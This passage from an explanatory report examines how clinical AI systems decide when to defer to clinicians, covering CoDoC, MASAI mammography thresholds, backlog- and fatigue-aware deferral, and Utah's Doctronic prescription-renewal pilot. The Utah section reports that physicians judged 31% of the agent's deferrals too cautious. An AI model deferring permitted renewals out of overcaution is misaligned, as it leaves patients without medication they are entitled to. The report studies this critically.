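MASAI assigns a second reader to the images most likely to show cancer, but a second reader is not always most useful on those images. A large, obvious tumour may score 10, but the first radiologist will see it anyway. An earlier system, CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), tried to estimate directly where a clinician's judgment would improve on the software's. Researchers at Google and DeepMind described it in a 2022 preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues), and published a version in *Nature Medicine* in 2023.

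CoDoC is a small add-on that leaves the diagnostic software unchanged and does not process images. It learns from past cases, each of which must include the software's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's verdict, and the true diagnosis as established by a biopsy or other follow-up.

First, the hospital fixes the score above which the software's answer counts as "disease". CoDoC then considers each score in turn and asks what would change if a clinician decided those cases instead. Below the cut-off, the software says "no disease", so deferral makes a difference only when the clinician says "disease". Some of these patients are ill, and deferral catches them. Others are healthy, and deferral causes a false alarm. CoDoC defers at that score if

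λ × share of ill patients gained > (1 − λ) × share of healthy patients wrongly recalled.

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on catching disease rather than avoiding false alarms. Above the cut-off, deferral changes the result only when the clinician says "no disease", and it is worthwhile if the false alarms avoided outweigh the cases missed.

Suppose that, for scores around 0.4, clinicians would catch 1% of all cancers in the population and wrongly recall 0.2% of all healthy women. With equal weights (λ = 0.5), the gain is 0.5 and the loss is 0.1, so CoDoC defers. If λ is 0.1, the gain is 0.1 and the loss is 0.18, so CoDoC does not defer.

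Thresholds are also hard to choose when a hospital has only a few dozen cancers on record, because many different thresholds may fit those cases equally well and most will do worse on new patients. CoDoC smooths the data before comparing the software with the clinician, so that a single case cannot move the threshold far. The smoothing helped on an American dataset that had only 26 cancers to learn from, but made almost no difference on large datasets.

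The main test used old mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. Double reading detected 67.6% of the cancers (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 96.1% of the women without cancer (its specificity). With one setting, CoDoC kept sensitivity about the same, at 68.3%, and raised specificity to 96.9%. The preprint describes this as 25% fewer false positives, although these rounded figures imply about 20%. With another setting, CoDoC raised sensitivity to 71.0%, but specificity fell to 95.1%.

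Readings fell from 2.1 per woman to 0.7, a larger saving than MASAI's, because about two-thirds of the images were left without any human reader. The study therefore deals with the cases that MASAI could not, but on much weaker evidence. It combined the software's answers with verdicts that radiologists had given years earlier in ordinary work. Radiologists who received only the deferred third of cases, and knew why, might decide differently, as clinicians did in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues when a message told them that the AI was deferring. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) call the work "purely theoretical" in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, a post introducing the system, and note that none of it took place in a clinic.

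The most useful result may be that CoDoC did not help the two most accurate of five commercial programs that read chest x-rays for tuberculosis. In records from 23,954 people in Dhaka, it improved the specificity of the other three by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points without a meaningful loss of sensitivity. To find out whether a better deferral rule could have helped the top two, the researchers let CoDoC defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores and trained it on the same cases they used to test it. Even then, it hardly improved on the software alone. There was no range of scores in which the radiologists were enough better than the software to be worth consulting.

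A hospital could run this check on its own records before it adopts a deferral rule based on confidence. Repeating the check afterwards would be harder, because no clinician would assess the cases the software decides alone. To find out whether clinicians would have done better on those cases, the hospital would have to keep sending a random sample of them to a clinician.

No trial seems to have used CoDoC to route live patients. Other researchers have tested the idea, also on stored cases. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for grading liver scarring that reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7% to 92.0% in its test sets. In early 2026, MASAI was still the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more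 interval cancers, cuts workload*.

### Whether a threshold set for workload stays safe

ScienceBlog reports that several Swedish and Danish screening programmes already use AI, largely because they lack staff. A programme that adopts an AI score to save time may also choose its threshold to save time, and that threshold might not be safe enough.

MASAI's own threshold is open to this objection. Among women with scores of 8 or 9, radiologists found 4.7 cancers per 1,000, close to the 5.1 per 1,000 they found in the double-reading arm at that stage. European guidelines recommend two readers for an ordinary screening population, and these women had about the same rate of detected cancer but only one reader. That reader had the software's marks, which may be a fair substitute for a second reader. Giving all these women a second reader would have meant about 37% fewer readings than in the double-reading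 arm, instead of 44% fewer. A programme with a worse shortage of radiologists could raise the threshold and reserve the second reader for the riskiest 1%.

Liu and colleagues designed their deferral method so that changing one weight reduces deferrals but also lowers accuracy. This adjustment is technically easy, but it is harder to notice when someone has given up too much accuracy.

The usual reply is that a programme can detect the harm by counting interval cancers. They were the main outcome in MASAI, and Lång and colleagues say that they set the 20% margin with both workload and interval cancers in mind. An increase of 20% would have meant about 19 more interval cancers in the AI arm and some 48,000 fewer readings, or one more cancer for roughly every 2,600 readings saved. People can reasonably disagree about whether that is an acceptable trade-off, but the researchers stated the margin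 in advance, and the trial's best estimate was that interval cancers went down.

Interval cancers are a better measure for a trial than for running a programme, partly because they take years to count. The last women joined MASAI in December 2022, and its interval cancer results appeared just over three years later. Interval cancers are also rare, so even with about 50,000 women in each arm, the trial could not rule out either a fall of a third or a rise of a sixth in their rate. Most programmes that change a threshold will also have no control group.

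Many interval cancers also occur without any reading error. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw nothing abnormal in 82 cases (68.9%). If the same proportion held in MASAI, only about 29 of the 93 interval cancers in the double-reading arm would have been visible at screening. If worse reading then led to an extra 19, the number of cancers that radiologists overlooked would rise by about two-thirds, but total interval cancers would rise by only 20%. A programme could get a more sensitive warning by having radiologists review the earlier images of every woman with an interval cancer and counting only the cancers that a reader should have caught.

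A good overall result can also hide harm to a smaller group, and invasive lobular cancers are a possible example. They can be hard to see on a mammogram and are more likely than the most common type to appear between screening rounds. MASAI's AI arm found 31 of them and the other arm found 40, even though the AI arm found more cancers overall. The difference may well be due to chance (the ratio is 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 1.23).

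A wider outcome would include some harm that counting only interval cancers would miss, such as a tumour that a reader overlooks and the next screening round finds after it has grown. Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, described in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, uses a wider outcome. The scarce resource in that trial is MRI. Women could join if their mammograms looked clear but their AI score was in the top 6.9%, and they were randomly assigned to have an MRI scan or not. The main outcome combines interval cancers with cancers that have grown beyond 15 mm or reached the lymph nodes, over 27 months.

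Programmes also need earlier warnings. During MASAI, the researchers watched for any drop in the recall rate below the usual 2.1%, which could have meant that radiologists were missing cancers. They also planned a safety check after 80,000 women and could have stopped the trial then if the AI arm was finding no more than 3 cancers per 1,000. Since the normal rate was about 5, this check would have caught only a very large drop in detection. Neither measure would detect a gradual decline in radiologists' attention, and Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists might rely too heavily on the software once they believe it is safe.

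The software also changes. MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, version 2.1 gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. About 45% of interval cancers scored 10 with both versions. Updating the software while keeping the same rule therefore changes which cancers go to one reader and which go to two, in this case probably for the better. Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's mammograms to run new versions on them. This would show which women a new version would send to two readers, but not what the radiologists would have decided after seeing the new score.

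## Deferring to clinicians who already have a backlog

In MASAI, an examination that scored 10 went to two radiologists regardless of how many images were waiting. A fixed threshold suits a screening programme, where the workload is fairly steady. On a ward, the number of deferred cases can double in an hour while the number of doctors stays the same. In the deferral rule that Saketos and colleagues derived from their model, the threshold for answering alone falls as the backlog grows, so the agent answers cases that it would have handed over on a quiet day. Whether a hospital should want this depends partly on costs that the model takes as given.

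### How the threshold moves

In the model, at most one case arrives per round. A language model proposes an answer with a confidence level. In the experiments, it answered each question 20 times, and the confidence level was the share of answers that matched the most common one. The system then either gives the proposed answer or queues the case for an expert, based only on the confidence level and the backlog.

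To the error and review costs of the basic deferral rule, the model adds a waiting cost, which each case in the backlog incurs in every round. The service rate is the chance that the experts finish a review in a given round. The best policy is to defer when

error cost × (1 − accuracy at this confidence level) > marginal cost of deferral.

The left side is unchanged. The marginal cost on the right is the review cost plus the increase in later costs from adding one more case to the queue. A case that joins a queue of nine waits for nine reviews, and cases that arrive afterwards wait for it. Saketos and colleagues calculate this increase exactly by working backwards from the last round, and prove that the threshold falls as the backlog grows.

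A simplified example shows the size of the effect. Suppose no further cases arrive. Adding a case to a backlog of *b* then adds a waiting cost of

waiting cost per round × (*b* + 1) / service rate,

because the experts must finish *b* + 1 reviews before the new case is done. Let an error cost 100, a review 5 and each round of waiting 1, and let the service rate be 0.5, so that a review takes two rounds on average. With no backlog, deferral costs 5 + 2 = 7, and the threshold is 93%. With nine cases waiting it costs 5 + 20 = 25, and the threshold is 75%. With nineteen it costs 45, and the threshold is 55%. (The paper starts counting a case's wait one round later, which would raise each threshold by one percentage point.) If more cases keep arriving, the thresholds are lower, because each deferral delays them too.

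If the agent has an 80% chance of getting a patient's case right, it sends the patient to a doctor at a quiet hour but gives its own answer when nine others are waiting. With 47 waiting, the penalty for deferring is 101, which is higher than the penalty for an error, so the agent never defers, even when its answer is almost certainly wrong.

These thresholds assume that one error is as bad as 100 rounds of waiting. If a round lasts five minutes, that is one patient waiting 8 hours and 20 minutes. This ratio greatly overstates the harm of waiting for a repeat prescription and greatly understates it for suspected sepsis. A hospital that used the same ratio for both would misjudge at least one of them.

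### Learning only from deferred cases

The example assumes that the agent's accuracy at each confidence level is already known. In the paper, the system has to estimate this accuracy during use. Nobody checks the cases it answers alone, so it learns whether its answer was right only when it defers a case and an expert finishes the review.

If the system gets feedback only on the cases it defers, some mistakes become permanent. Suppose it is usually wrong at one confidence level but happens to be right in the first few cases clinicians review. Its estimated accuracy is then too high, so it stops deferring cases at that level and never receives the reviews that would correct the estimate. An estimate that starts too low does less damage, because the system keeps deferring and the next reviews raise it.

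Saketos and colleagues therefore have their algorithm estimate its accuracy cautiously. The estimate at every level is zero until the first review comes back, and is then kept below the observed average. Suppose 80% of the reviewed answers at some level were right. By the paper's formula, in a run of 100,000 cases, the algorithm would estimate its accuracy there at about 10% after ten reviews, 55% after a hundred and 73% after a thousand. Clinicians would have to do many extra reviews early on, when a new system is also likely to need most of their attention for other reasons.

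The researchers tested this on three sets of questions. The medical set, MedMCQA, has 187,005 multiple-choice questions, mostly from medical entrance and professional examinations. On this set, agreement between answers was a poor guide to accuracy. When one model, Qwen3-4B, gave the same answer to a question all 20 times, it was right 79% of the time. When fewer of its answers matched, its accuracy hardly varied with how many did.

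The test used 100,000 questions drawn from the set. The table shows how much more loss each method incurred than the best policy for someone who knew the model's accuracy from the start. One wrong answer counts as a loss of 1.

| Method (Qwen3-4B, MedMCQA) | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| Pessimistic algorithm | 100 |
| Less cautious version of it | 40 |
| Same rule, using observed averages | 2,237 |
| Same rule, treating agreement as calibrated confidence | 2,579 |
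| Two learning algorithms that ignore the backlog | 5,248 and 7,611 |

Of these mistakes, ignoring the backlog hurt performance most, but only because a backlog formed. In a shorter test with a service rate of 1, an expert cleared each case before the next arrived, and the algorithms that ignored the backlog did as well as those that accounted for it.

The test used the answer key as the "expert" instead of clinicians, reviews took a random number of rounds, and the models were small. The penalty for an error was also only four times the penalty for a review. At that ratio, the accuracy required for the system to answer alone never exceeds about 69%, which few hospitals would accept for an important decision. The results support the learning method, but they don't show what a clinical threshold should be.

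The system also learns more slowly when clinicians are busiest. In a separate simulation of 50,000 cases, Saketos and colleagues raised the penalty for waiting a hundredfold. The system then deferred fewer cases and had about 11,000 completed reviews to learn from, down from about 25,000.

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, studied the same problem for social media posts. Besides the ordinary queue, their algorithm keeps a second one for posts whose review would improve later decisions. The second queue holds at most one post at a time, which reviewers take before any in the ordinary queue. A hospital could easily copy this method, and would then keep checking its agent through a busy night while giving clinicians only one extra case at a time.

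### Whether the agent should answer alone when clinicians are busy

The main reason to lower the threshold is that waiting also harms patients. In the example with nineteen cases ahead and five-minute rounds, a patient would wait more than three hours for a review. If her condition is getting worse and the agent is probably right, she may be better off with its answer now.

A fixed threshold doesn't guarantee her a review either. When the service rate was 0.2, the two algorithms that ignored the backlog had a full queue in 41% to 56% of rounds. A system with a full queue has to answer alone, however doubtful its answer is. Under heavy load, some patients therefore miss review under either rule, but a fixed threshold excludes those who arrive when the queue is full, while a moving threshold excludes those for whom the system's answer is most likely to be right. The moving threshold also rises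 again when clinicians have time. Lykouris and Weng point out that fixed thresholds waste reviewers' time in quiet periods, when they could check cases just outside the usual range.

The objection is that patients who fall ill at busy times get less safe care through no fault of their own. The table shows how much less safe care was at five service rates in a simulation by Saketos and colleagues, which used artificial data. The results count every deferred case as correct.

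| Service rate | Average threshold | Correct answers | Average backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 88% | 99% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 76% | 96% | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 66% | 91% | 0.55 |
| 0.4 | 51% | 84% | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 27% | 77% | 0.74 |

In the table, the share of wrong answers rose from under 1% to 23% as reviews became slower, but the average backlog never reached one case. Hospital managers usually notice a staff shortage because patients wait. Here the system keeps the queue short by sending fewer cases to it, so a manager who watched only the queue would think staffing was adequate. The patients who got wrong answers might not know that a doctor would have seen them on another day.

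This matters most when the shortage is permanent. After a motorway accident, the threshold might drop for two hours and then recover. In a hospital that never has enough doctors at night, it would stay low every night, and a setting meant for emergencies would become the ordinary standard of care. A moving threshold is therefore much easier to justify for a short surge than for chronic understaffing. A hospital could tell the two apart by recording every case that the agent settled alone but would have deferred had there been no backlog, and if that list is long every week, the hospital needs more clinicians.

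### Repairing the rule

The model gives every case the same waiting cost. On the night shift, though, an hour's delay might matter little for the man whose blood thinner is not yet due and a great deal for the student with falling blood pressure. Giving urgent cases a higher waiting cost, with no other change, makes things worse. Suppose the student's waiting cost is 5 per round and she joins the end of a queue of nine. Her wait costs 100 and her review 5, and the total is more than the cost of an error, so the agent never defers her case, even though she needs the doctor most.

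The order of review has to change as well. If she goes to the front, her own wait costs 10, and delaying each of the nine others by two rounds adds 18. Including the review, deferral costs 33 in total, and her threshold is 67%. If a mistake about her is also five times as bad as usual, the threshold is 93%, the same as for an ordinary patient with no backlog. So severity has to affect the waiting cost, the error cost and the patient's place in the queue.

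Lykouris and Weng's rule weighs the expected harm of leaving a post unreviewed against the number of posts of the same type that are waiting, so a rare type can reach a reviewer even when there is a long line of common ones. Their algorithm chooses the next post from the type with the longest line, adjusted for how hard the type is to review. This keeps the lines short, but a ward would have to put urgency first.

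Care during the wait also changes the threshold. Saketos and colleagues leave out interim actions, so a waiting patient receives no care. If nurses can give fluids and check blood pressure every ten minutes, an hour's wait does less harm, and the agent has less reason to answer alone. The table shows what happens in the simplified example if interim care cuts the harm from waiting to a quarter, or if a second clinician doubles the service rate.

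| Cases waiting | Original threshold | With interim care | With a second clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 94.5% | 94% |
| 9 | 75% | 90% | 85% |
| 19 | 55% | 85% | 75% |

In these figures, interim care helps more than the second clinician, but the comparison understates the clinician's benefit because it doesn't count the effect of shortening the backlog. The result also depends on whether a safe interim action exists, and there may be none for a patient who may need surgery tonight.

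A hospital could also list kinds of case that the agent may never settle alone. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, recommends this for actions that are irreversible, have a high impact or are new to the system. It also proposes that the organisation set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. When the load exceeds that maximum, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers, rather than change the threshold for deferral.

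Some of this would work on a ward. For example, an agent that reviews routine repeat prescriptions can stop at midnight and start again at eight. But a hospital cannot stop sick people from arriving, and slowing the system down makes them wait, which is the harm the moving threshold was meant to avoid.

The list of protected cases should include value conflicts such as the widow's, since a long queue doesn't give the agent authority to decide them. But the list can't be very long. If clinicians finish one review every two rounds on average and protected cases arrive more often than that, the backlog will grow without limit. The hospital will then need more staff or a shorter list.

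*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) avoids a moving backlog by fixing in advance the long-run share of cases that humans and software each handle. A hospital might decide that humans will handle 10% of cases. As with a fixed number of reviews, the best policy gives humans the cases where they improve most on the software. A case goes to a clinician only if the gain in accuracy is above a threshold set by the humans' share. If the hospital publishes the share, staff and patients know how much human review to expect, and nobody can reduce it quietly. However, a fixed share doesn't protect clinicians from a surge, because 10% of 400 cases is twice as much work as 10% of 200. The threshold also doesn't depend on how long anyone waits.

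### Which cases miss review

When reviewers cannot keep up, the order in which they review cases determines which patients miss review. Arslan (2026), in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias or Help Catch It?*, tested this in a simulated disaster ward with five or eight beds. Patients arrived in matched pairs with the same condition and written history, but differed in one irrelevant attribute, such as nationality, religion or brand of phone. Arslan counted different outcomes within a pair as biased, because that attribute was the only difference in the patients' cases that could explain them.

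In one arm, a single language model judged how ill each patient was, allocated the bed and checked its own decision. In the other, four models assessed patients, three allocated beds and two audited the decisions. Arslan ran 192 episodes with 2,304 pairs, and varied the number of beds, the pattern of arrivals and the auditors' capacity. Bias occurred in 6.9% of pairs with one model and 6.1% with nine, which was not a measurable difference.

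Auditors caught less of the bias when they had less capacity. With effectively unlimited capacity, they reviewed every biased decision and caught 81.6% of them. With capacity for one review per time step, they reviewed 65.6% of the biased decisions and caught 85.7% of those, so their judgement did not measurably change. But the share of biased decisions that went uncaught, leaving no trace in the record, rose from 18.4% to 43.8%.

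Arslan then reran the overloaded episodes with a queue in which auditors reviewed first the decisions that refused a patient treatment or whose stated reasons mentioned a protected attribute. Coverage rose from 65.6% to 91.7% with the same number of reviews per time step. The share of bias caught rose from 56.2% to 79.2%, though this gain could be due to chance (p = .092).

A first-come queue has the same weakness as a fixed threshold with a full backlog, because whether a decision gets checked depends on when it was made. Arslan's reordering works well because it is based on signs of the specific fault the auditors are looking for. A queue ordered by the agent's confidence might have missed these cases, since a model can assign high confidence to a biased decision.

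These percentages come from small samples. They match 21 of 32 biased pairs reviewed in the first-come queue and 22 of 24 in the reordered one. The finding that judgement held up is based on only 21 reviewed pairs, of which auditors caught 18. A 95% interval for that rate runs from about 65% to 95%, so judgement could have become much worse without the test showing it. Arslan used one older model, GPT-4o-mini, for every role, and the study has not been peer reviewed.

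Reordering the queue also makes patients depend on whoever assigns the priorities. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) compared an agent's urgency ratings with clinicians' on 467 readings from remote patient monitoring. The agent rated 105 readings (22.5%) as more urgent than the clinicians did, and 38 (8.1%) as less urgent. Two reviewers looked at the 17 most extreme cases of higher urgency and sided with the agent in 88% to 94% of them, so some of the higher ratings were probably correct. The 38 lower ratings are more worrying, because new arrivals can keep overtaking a patient whose rating is too low, while a first-come queue would still give her a turn. A maximum wait, after which any case moves to the front, would limit the damage from a wrong rating.

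### When reviewers get tired

Arslan had expected auditors' judgement to get worse under load, because research on human auditors suggested that time pressure impairs it. It did not get worse in the simulation, but a hospital can infer little about its doctors from this. Each simulated audit was a separate call to a language model, which doesn't get tired from earlier audits. A person who has reviewed 80 cases since midnight may well be less careful with the next one.

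*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a deferral system that models how the reviewer's accuracy changes with the number of cases already handled in the session. Accuracy rises briefly as the reviewer warms up, then falls, slowly at first and then faster, towards a minimum. FALCON learns when to defer based on both the image and the reviewer's workload so far, within a set limit on deferrals. It might handle an easy case early on to save the reviewer's attention for a hard one, and it might keep a hard case late in the session because the reviewer is by then no better than the software.

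Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four methods that assume constant human accuracy, averaging accuracy over every possible division of work between the software and the reviewer. They simulated the reviewers using curves that describe how accuracy changes with fatigue. On slides of colon tissue, FALCON scored 84.1 and the best of the other methods scored 83.2. The gap was wider on everyday photographs, at 74.0 against 71.0, and grew further when the simulated reviewers tired quickly. FALCON also did best in a check that used a curve from a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings.

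Treating those two rates as the reviewer's overall accuracy gives a rough estimate of how such a decline changes the threshold. With the usual penalties of 100 for an error and 5 for a review, and no backlog, the agent should defer to the fresh reviewer when its confidence is below 73% and to the tired one when it is below 61%. Fatigue lowers the threshold as a backlog does, but at different times. By six in the morning, the queue may be empty and the doctor exhausted. Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right, so under their rule the agent would use its highest threshold then and send the doctor every doubtful case.

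Both models also leave out the simplest remedy, a break. FALCON's reviewers recover only between sessions, so the model cannot estimate how much a half-hour break would help. It also treats every case as equally tiring, although the deferred ones are likely to be the hardest.

A hospital can measure its own fatigue curve instead of using one from 1997. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends adding known errors to the stream of cases and recording how many the reviewers catch, how long cases wait and how long each review takes. If doctors catch 90% of the planted errors at ten in the evening and 70% at five in the morning, the hospital has a reason to change the rota as well as the threshold. The planted cases also take up review time, so the hospital can add only a few on a busy night.

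## Utah's prescription-renewal pilot and what prescribers want handed over

A prescription renewal can often wait for days without harm, but a patient who runs out of tablets goes untreated until the prescription is renewed. Utah is testing an agent that either recommends a renewal or defers the case to a physician. Doctronic, a telehealth company based in New York, runs the agent for people in Utah with chronic conditions.

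### What Utah allowed

Utah law normally lets only licensed people prescribe. In 2024 the legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend particular state rules while a company tests an AI service. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out Doctronic's terms. Despite the title, the parties had signed it by 24 October 2025. For 12 months, the state's licensing division would take no action against Doctronic for unlicensed practice if the company kept to the terms. Federal law still applied, and injured patients could still sue.

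The agreement lists 192 drugs, including statins, inhalers, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The agent may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug or change a dose. Controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics are excluded. Drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring are also excluded, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), but the list includes the diabetes drug metformin and the blood thinner apixaban. In the same memorandum, the office notes that kidney results matter for metformin and proposes requiring current laboratory results for apixaban.

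A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software compares the photo with records of dispensed prescriptions from the Surescripts network. It then asks the patient whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and recent tests.

The agent must defer if the case falls outside clinical guidelines, the information conflicts, or the drug may be causing complications. It must also defer if the case's complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", but the agreement gives no values for these. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point.

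However, if the software can't identify the patient or read the label, perhaps because the label is smudged, it gives the patient an email address for technical support. It neither renews the prescription nor refers the patient to a physician.

Physician review decreases in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review of renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | All, before they reach the pharmacy |
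| 2 | Next 1,000 | All, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5–10% each month |

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes the first phase differently, as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. A total of 250 patients spread over 192 drugs would be little more than one patient per drug. Even if none of the 250 came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 1 in 80. The agreement lists what to measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the agent, but it sets no threshold for moving to the next phase.

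### When the tablets run out

The agreement promises "immediate physician attention" for urgent cases. It sets no deadline for other deferred cases and doesn't provide for the patient's medication supply in the meantime, so by default the prescription lapses. It includes the time from request to pharmacy as a measure only in phase 3.

For some drugs, a delayed renewal is dangerous. A patient with an irregular heartbeat may take apixaban to prevent a stroke, and the protection wears off within days of the last tablet. If the agent defers because it can't find a recent kidney result, it avoids the risk of renewing the wrong dose but leaves the patient at risk of a clot. The basic deferral rule doesn't account for the harm of going without treatment unless someone adds it.

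The policy office cites an estimate that links about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. The figure includes people who forget their tablets, can't afford them or choose to stop, so faster renewals would prevent only some of these deaths.

An emergency refill is a possible interim action for deferred patients in Utah. State rules already let a pharmacist dispense one without the prescriber's authorisation if the drug is not controlled, the patient is using it and the pharmacy has it on file. The refill can be for 30 days or for the quantity last dispensed. The office mentions this rule as a precedent for renewing with limited information, but neither the agreement nor the memorandum includes emergency refills as a step for deferred patients.

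A refill would suit only some deferrals. If the agent lacks just a kidney result, a few days' supply would last until the patient has a blood test. If a patient on apixaban reports black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, more tablets could worsen the bleeding, and the patient needs a doctor at once. The agent would therefore have to send the pharmacy or physician its reason for deferring along with the request.

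The office's May 2026 proposals make this more pressing. Before each refill of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the agent would ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new painkillers and planned procedures, and would refer the case to a physician if the patient answered yes to any question. Current laboratory results would also have to be on file. The checks are sensible, but they will leave more patients waiting, and the office proposed no bridging supply for them.

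Doctronic could also reduce the harm by ordering its queue so that physicians see a patient with two tablets left before one with twenty. It could do this if it asked patients how many tablets they have left, but the interview set out in the agreement has no such question.

### The first five months

The state published early results in May. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It deferred the other 28%, and physicians considered 69% of the deferrals appropriate and 31% too cautious. These percentages give the following counts per 1,000 requests.

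| Agent's choice | Physician saw no need for more | Physician wanted more information or agreed with deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend renewal (720) | 655 | 65 |
| Defer (280) | 87 | 193 |

Physicians thought 258 of the 1,000 requests needed something more, and the agent deferred 193 of them (about 75%). In phase 1, a physician catches the other 65 before the prescription goes out. In phase 2, the patient may already have the tablets. In phase 3, a random check of 5–10% would find only three to seven of them.

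Many of the 65 may be harmless, since in most of them the physician presumably wanted a laboratory result that would have turned out normal. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from spring 2026, Doctronic rated the disagreements reported by then as minor-to-moderate risk at most, and nobody had reported a serious safety incident. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, adds that physicians agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with one another.

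The 87 overcautious deferrals do little harm in phase 1, because every patient waits for a physician anyway. From phase 2 only the deferred patients wait, so the same caution could leave some of them without tablets. The policy office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, which is fair for phase 1 but would need to be reconsidered before phase 2.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that Doctronic's own physicians supplied these judgments and that the sample was small. The state has since started an independent review. The physicians also judged each renewal from the information the agent had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem the agent had failed to ask about. The diagnostic agent that never ordered a lipase test made the same kind of omission.

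On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused the next day. Officials argued in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was safe because a physician still reviewed every renewal. This is a good answer for phase 1, but the board was worried about what would come after it.

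HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported on 4 November that Utah had kept the programme and dropped two drugs from the list, though the state's slides mention only one. The original 12 months ended in late October. The agreement allows one extension of up to a year, but the article does not report whether the state granted it. No public report seems to announce a move to phase 2.

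Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots that Utah has approved, announced on 5 October. One of them, August AI, is a second renewal service, and it needs written approval from regulators before it reduces human review. Another, Nolla Health, is an acne service that starts new prescriptions. Nolla met the licensing board before its pilot was approved, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

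### What prescribers would let an agent do

In *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), LaRocco, Tan and colleagues asked 136 US prescribers about agents that prescribe without a physician reviewing each decision, as Doctronic's would in phase 3. They recruited through email lists at several institutions, but most respondents came from one university-associated hospital system. Three-quarters of respondents were physicians, and most of the rest were nurse practitioners. Of all respondents, 86% already used AI at work.

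Support was highest for renewals of low-risk drugs, at 23.5% for patients without complex conditions and 14% for patients with them. For new prescriptions and renewals of high-risk drugs, support was about 5% or lower, and more than 83% of respondents were opposed. Respondents could also choose "neutral", so not all of the 76.5% who did not support the simplest renewals opposed them.

Utah's list mixes drugs that these clinicians might judge very differently. It includes cetirizine, an allergy tablet, and three blood thinners for which the state now wants extra checks. The survey therefore gives some limited support for a pilot with a much shorter list.

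The researchers also asked about a safeguard that makes an agent hand a case to a clinician when its calibrated confidence falls below a threshold. Two-thirds of respondents (67.4%) would not permit an agent to prescribe without this safeguard, but that does not mean they would permit one that had it.

Respondents then compared two agents that deferred with one that never did, on a five-point scale from much worse to much better for patient safety. The agent with calibrated confidence averaged 3.71, and the one with uncalibrated confidence averaged 2.06. Clinicians thus rated a badly calibrated safeguard as worse than none, perhaps because people would trust it. These ratings may underrate systems like Decision2Care, whose uncalibrated confidence still identified most of its errors.

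### What the clinician should see

LaRocco and colleagues distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which is close to the ambiguity described earlier, from epistemic uncertainty, which is close to novelty. Uncertainty is aleatoric when, for example, several treatments are reasonable and the evidence favours none. The researchers gave clinicians a case of each kind, without using these names, and asked what a deferring agent should show them.

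| Preferred display | Ambiguous case | Too little relevant experience |
|---|---|---|
| Competing options with confidence scores | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Clinical data, no recommendation | 15.3% | 46.9% |

A list of options gives the clinician a useful summary of the evidence when a case is ambiguous. In an unfamiliar case, the agent's suggestions have no tested basis, but the clinician might follow them anyway because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation even when it is wrong. Prescribers' preferences shifted strongly between the two cases, but fewer than half wanted no recommendation even in the unfamiliar one.

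Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, found that doctors kept trusting a wrong label even when they could see the results. In their first experiment, 105 doctors each treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors learned each outcome straight after their decision.

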